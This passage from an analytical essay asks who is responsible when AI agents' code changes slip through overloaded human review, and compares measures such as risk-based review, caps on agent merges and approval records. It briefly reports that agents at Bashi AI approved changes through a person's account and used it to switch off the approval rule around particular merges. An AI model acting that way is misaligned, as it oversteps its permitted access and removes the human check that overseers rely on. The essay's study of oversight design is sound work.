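Accountability can make a reviewer use her time more carefully, but it doesn't give her more time. If her queue has grown as fast as Meta's, and fear of blame makes her read as closely as she used to, she will get through about a third of it in the same hours. She can then refuse the rest, approve it unread or work late. Refusing it would make her employer's software safer, but only if the employer accepted the delay. A stricter ownership rule without more review time will therefore probably help most with short changes, which she already had time to read properly.

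The same limit applies to the engineer at Amazon. If engineers expect to have to explain why they followed an AI tool's advice, some will look up the page it came from and notice the date, provided the tool shows which page it used. But each engineer has to notice the date separately. Someone who corrects the page, or stops the tool from reading it, prevents the mistake for all of them.

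## Dividing responsibility for one faulty change

A fictional case with round numbers makes it easier to divide responsibility for a failure between the reviewer who missed a fault and the people who arranged her work. A company's agents write 1,000 changes, of which 20 have a serious defect. Careful review takes 45 minutes per change and catches 60% of the defects, so eight would get through. The schedule allows only 15 minutes per change, and review at that pace catches 20%, so 16 get through. One of those 16 changes makes the invoice page write customers' home addresses to a log that outside contractors can read.

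If careful review would also have caught everything that hurried review did, eight of the 16 defects would have reached customers anyway, and the other eight reached them because of the schedule. The approval record doesn't show which group the invoice page belongs to, so there is a one in two chance that a careful reviewer would have stopped it and the schedule was therefore responsible. This doesn't mean that the reviewer and her manager each deserve half the blame, because if she used her 15 minutes well, she was not at fault in either case.

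The manager may not be at fault either. Careful review of all 1,000 changes would take 750 hours instead of 250, and the extra 500 hours would stop eight defects, or about 63 hours for each. If a typical defect costs the company and its customers more than 63 hours of review, the schedule was a mistake. If it costs less, the manager can defend the schedule as reasonable, but he has then accepted eight extra defects in exchange for faster review and can't blame a reviewer when one of them turns up.

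*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a person who reviews 300 of an agent's proposals a day. It treats her approvals as evidence that the oversight design failed, and places the remedy at the earlier step where the error entered. It also notes that no court has yet divided responsibility between the party an agent acts for and the person who reviews the agent's work.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

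A reviewer of agent-written code is overseeing an AI system. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that someone oversees such a system effectively only if she meets four conditions. Causal power means she can make a real difference to the system or its effects. Epistemic access means she knows enough about the risk and how to avert it. Self-control means she can choose any action open to her and carry it out, which includes being able to stay focused on the task. Fitting intentions means she wants to reduce the risk, as her role requires.

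On their account, anyone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for dealing with the risk. A responsible person who also has fitting intentions is effective. Each of the four conditions is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

The hurried reviewer had causal power over the invoice page because she could have refused the change. Sterz and colleagues distinguish pseudo-options, such as a stop button that doesn't work, from options that are real but unattractive. She had a real but unattractive option to refuse one change while a colleague waited for it. Refusing every change she had no time to read carefully is closer to a pseudo-option, because 250 hours are enough to review only 333 changes carefully, and she and her colleagues would have to refuse the other 667.

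The reviewer's intentions were fine, but her epistemic access was poor, since 15 minutes gave her little chance to learn who could read the log. Her self-control is harder to judge, because 98% of the changes she reads have nothing seriously wrong with them, and Sterz and colleagues say that oversight fails if the work is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander.

An experiment supports the emphasis on real choices. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone. Whenever the drone got into trouble, the screen showed six possible actions, of which an AI system left one, two, four or all six available. After a crash, participants with only one available action felt less responsible than the others, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. Participants with one action did not compensate by holding the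 drone's developer more responsible.

All participants in the experiment could also reject all the actions, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because it would not have saved the drone. A reviewer has a better option, because refusing a pull request does prevent the harm. The study measured how responsible people felt, which can differ from how responsible they were. Still, a reviewer who thinks her team will accept only an approval may come to feel the way those participants did.

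### Changing one fact at a time

In the original case and all four variations, the company compensates the customers, because data protection and product liability claims are brought against organisations, not their employees. Whoever is on call deletes the log. The explanations, the blame and the lasting repairs vary much more, as the table shows.

| Version | Submitter | Reviewer | Manager | Tool maker |
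|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer used her 15 minutes well | Explains what she checked herself; blame if she checked nothing | Explains what she read; no blame | Explains and reconsiders the schedule; blame if he never weighed its cost | Explains why the agent logged addresses |
| The reviewer had time but did not read | No change | Explains why she approved it unread; most of the blame | Explains why nobody noticed unread approvals | No change |
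| The reviewer had warned of overload | No change | Explains what she read; no blame for a fault that was hard to see | Explains why he ignored her; most of the blame; shortens the queue | No change |
| The submitter hid what the agent did | Explains the deception; most of the blame; corrects the description | Explains what she relied on; little or no blame | Explains how the team checks submitters' statements | No change |
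| The tool maker knew of this type of defect | No change | Explains what she read; no blame | Explains whether any warning reached the team | Explains its silence; most of the blame; fixes the agent and warns other customers |

In the original version, defenders of the ownership rule could decide either way, depending on what ownership means. If it means explaining the change and helping to repair the damage, the reviewer owes both. If it means fault, they have to say she should have refused a change she had no time to read. Critics would answer that she had no time to read two-thirds of the queue, and that blaming her would make her a moral crumple zone. Those who want the company to answer would ask her for a short account of what she read and the manager for a longer one about the schedule. The critics have the better argument about blame here, unless the faulty line was so obvious that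 15 minutes was ample time to spot it.

Now suppose that the reviewer had a free afternoon and approved the page without opening the diff. She would be to blame under all three positions, although under the third, the company would still have to explain why its process accepted an unread approval. She could point out that careful review misses 40% of defects, so the addresses might have leaked even if she had read the diff carefully. She would still have neglected her job, even though it is uncertain whether that caused the leak.

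This version exposes a weakness in the four conditions. Sterz and colleagues define epistemic access as having sufficient knowledge of one's situation, but the condition works only if it counts what the reviewer could have learned with reasonable effort. Otherwise, it would wrongly clear her of moral responsibility because she never looked. The older knowledge condition for blame treats ignorance that is a person's own fault in the same way. On this reading, her power, access and self-control were adequate and only her intentions fell short. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes that designers may be unable to stop people with the wrong intentions from doing the job badly, though satisfying work may make good intentions more likely.

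Suppose instead that the reviewer had told her manager a month earlier that nobody could read the changes properly any more, and he had told her to keep up. Her own power, knowledge and self-control are the same as in the original version, so testing her alone gives the same result. But the manager, who always had power over the schedule, now also knew that it was preventing proper review. Sterz and colleagues allow several people to be responsible for the same risk, and applying their conditions to the manager would show that he is one of them.

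If the company blamed her, critics would call this the clearest crumple zone of the five. Those who want the company held accountable would add that her warning was exactly the kind of feedback an accountability sink stops. A strict defender of the ownership rule could fairly object that she kept approving changes she had said she could not check. Her colleagues took each approval to mean more than it did. That justifies criticising how she recorded her reviews, but it hardly makes the leak her fault.

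In the next version, the agent noted that it had switched on detailed logging to trace a bug. The submitter deleted the note and wrote that she had tested the page by hand and that the logging was unchanged. The kernel's form of the ownership rule handles this well because it holds the submitter responsible, whereas under "you merged it, you own it" responsibility falls on someone she deceived. Critics and supporters of company responsibility would also blame the submitter, though the company still pays.

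Deception is probably rarer than ignorance. In the company survey by Newman and colleagues, 24% of developers said that, at least half the time, they reviewed pull requests whose author could not explain or justify a change. Among those who compared this with the time before AI, 49% said it happened more often and 26% less often. A submitter who doesn't understand the agent's change leaves the reviewer almost as badly informed as one who lies about it. She deserves less blame than a liar, but she still should not have requested a review.

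Finally, suppose that several customers had told the tool maker that its agent tended to log whole customer records, and it neither fixed the fault nor told anyone. It could have acted, and it knew about a fault that the others in this case did not. Defenders of the ownership rule could reply that the tool maker told customers in its terms to check everything. A general warning is little help to someone with 15 minutes, but a specific one about logging might have led the reviewer straight to the faulty line. This is the strongest case for making the tool maker contribute to what the company pays, if the contract and the law allow it. If the tool maker did send a warning and the manager never passed it on, most of the blame moves to him.

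### Less to work out, and less to read

Several measures would make it fairer to hold the reviewer responsible for her approval, and some take much more time than others. One is to stop submitters from leaving her their share of the work. Rahman and colleagues call this share "reviewability debt", meaning the extra work reviewers take on when a pull request looks complete but leaves its purpose, scope, testing or ownership unsettled. They compare it with technical debt, the shortcuts in code that make later changes harder, except that the reviewer has to do the extra work immediately. If she spends ten of her 15 minutes working out what the invoice page is for, she has five left to look for defects.

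Rahman and colleagues asked practitioners which one team guideline they would change to deal better with AI-written pull requests. In 171 usable answers, the most common proposals were setting rules on when AI use is acceptable (36.8%) and requiring evidence suited to the type of change (33.3%). A database change, for example, would come with a trial run and a plan for undoing it. Respondents also proposed limiting how many AI-written pull requests enter the queue (17.5%), sending sensitive changes to the people who own that part of the system (15.2%), making changes smaller and more focused (14%), and giving agents better instructions (9.4%).

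The survey did not test whether these proposals work. Newman and colleagues found similar preferences. When developers picked the two most helpful measures they had used or seen, 27% chose having submitters review their own changes first and 26% chose giving reviewers more context about the submitter's intent. Both measures take submitters' time, which slows the arrival of new pull requests. But a submitter who knows what her change is for can explain it in two minutes, which may save the reviewer ten minutes.

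Limits on review load help more directly, but they require a larger sacrifice of output or reviewers' time. If the fictional company kept its 250 hours of review and required 45 minutes for each change, it could merge at most 333 changes instead of 1,000. The share of changes that have a serious defect and still pass review would fall from 1.6% to 0.8%. To keep merging 1,000 changes, the company would have to triple its reviewing hours.

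Limiting the size of each pull request takes fewer resources than adding reviewers or hours. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 18% of developers had used or seen such limits, and 11% ranked them among their two most helpful measures, or about three in five of those with experience of them. For extra reviewers or hours, the figures were 31% and 11%, or about one in three. Newman and colleagues warn that a measure people call helpful may not have improved their reviews.

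A company can also limit its agents. Meta's RADAR system caps how many changes each type of automated task may merge per day without human review. The cap ranges from 10 to 2,000, depending on the task type's record. According to Adams and colleagues, a type of task qualifies only after 60 days without a production incident, with few reversals and few rejections by people. Because the cap restricts the agent's output, nobody has to read faster to keep up.

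Matching review to risk offers the best balance between safety and speed. Suppose the fictional company has a risk model as good as the example from Meta, in which the riskiest 10% of changes include 60% of those that later cause trouble. The 100 riskiest changes contain 12 of the 20 defects. Careful review of those 100 takes 75 hours and catches about seven defects. Hurried review of the other 900 takes 225 hours and catches one or two of their eight. Compared with hurried review of every change, this approach takes 50 more hours and lets about 11 defects escape instead of 16. That is roughly ten hours for each extra defect caught, compared with 63 if reviewers read everything carefully.

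The real gain would be smaller if defects in risky changes were also harder to find. Meta's median review time was 35% shorter for changes that went through RADAR than for those that people reviewed, but RADAR selects the easy changes. Still, this is the only measure here with evidence from a large company that it can save time.

A protected right to refuse would let a reviewer send a change back without harming her performance rating. There seems to be no study of its effects on code review. Sterz and colleagues write that people who have to file a report whenever they override a system may stop overriding it, which is a reason to make refusing as easy as approving. How much sound work a reviewer delays depends on which changes she refuses. If she sent back 100 of the 1,000 changes at random, she would on average delay 98 sound ones to stop two bad ones.

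She can do better by refusing changes that nobody could review properly. Many of Rahman and colleagues' respondents already put off AI-written pull requests for such reasons, most often because the description was vague (64.9%) or the change was very large and not split up (51%). A company that protected reviewers who refused changes on these grounds would lose some speed, but mostly on changes that their submitters still needed to work on. That protection would also have given the reviewer who warned her manager an alternative to approving.

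### Records, accounts and settings

An approval could state what the reviewer checked. The invoice page's reviewer might write that she had read the diff but had not run the code or checked who could read the log. If each statement took a minute, 1,000 of them would take about 17 hours and add 7% to reviewing time. Her colleagues would know what nobody had checked, and she could show later that she had not claimed to check more than she did.

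In 1976, Michael Fagan introduced formal code inspections, in which a trained moderator led a small team through the code with a written checklist and recorded the defects. He reported that inspections could find up to 80% of errors before testing. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* describes how developers later gave up much of this rigour for speed, after studies found that the meetings added little to what people found while preparing alone. Those studies didn't test the checklists, so they don't show whether a written checklist would help today.

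A form can also make matters worse, because a reviewer with 15 minutes may tick every box and leave a false record of what she checked. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people who program with agents, concludes that leaving the final approval to users does not establish meaningful responsibility, because they may not understand the code well enough to judge it. Writing down what she checked doesn't give a reviewer that understanding. The form is useful only if she can write "not checked" without a penalty, so it depends on the right to refuse.

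Rahman and colleagues want submitters to provide a matching record, a "stewardship trace". It would state what the agent generated, what a person revised, which tests someone ran, what remains uncertain and who will maintain the code. This might make an honest but hurried submitter check more. The dishonest submitter in the fictional case could falsify the trace as easily as she deleted the agent's note, unless the tool recorded what the agent did.

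Separate accounts for agents would at least show who submitted an approval. Manji's agents at Bashi AI approved changes through his account, and he found that they had also used it to switch off the approval rule around particular merges. He warns that separate accounts are not enough, because on GitHub the permission to open pull requests also lets an account submit reviews. He recommends counting approvals only from a list of people and letting only people change the rules.

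Creating the accounts takes little work, but waiting for a person to approve a change can cause long delays. At Bashi AI, the median time from opening a pull request to merging it rose from 1 hour to 21.7 hours after the team began working under its approval rule. But changes to testing and a backlog contributed to that rise, and agents gave many of the approvals. Despite the longer waits, the number of merges per week nearly tripled over the same period.

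All these measures depend on settings that somebody has to choose, such as the size limit for a change or the level of risk that requires a person to read it. Farrag and Saber had to infer the default for nine of the 15 controls that can hold an agent's work for a check, because the vendor did not state it. A company that wants to know what its tools allow therefore needs someone to find out and keep track.

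The European Union's AI Act offers a model for that role. It requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Farrag and Saber found nothing in the law that classes coding agents as high-risk, so a software company would have to adopt the idea voluntarily. If the owner can adjust the agent's settings but has no say over the schedule or the number of reviewers, the company has only created another person to blame. She needs enough authority to act when a reviewer tells her that nobody can read the changes any more.
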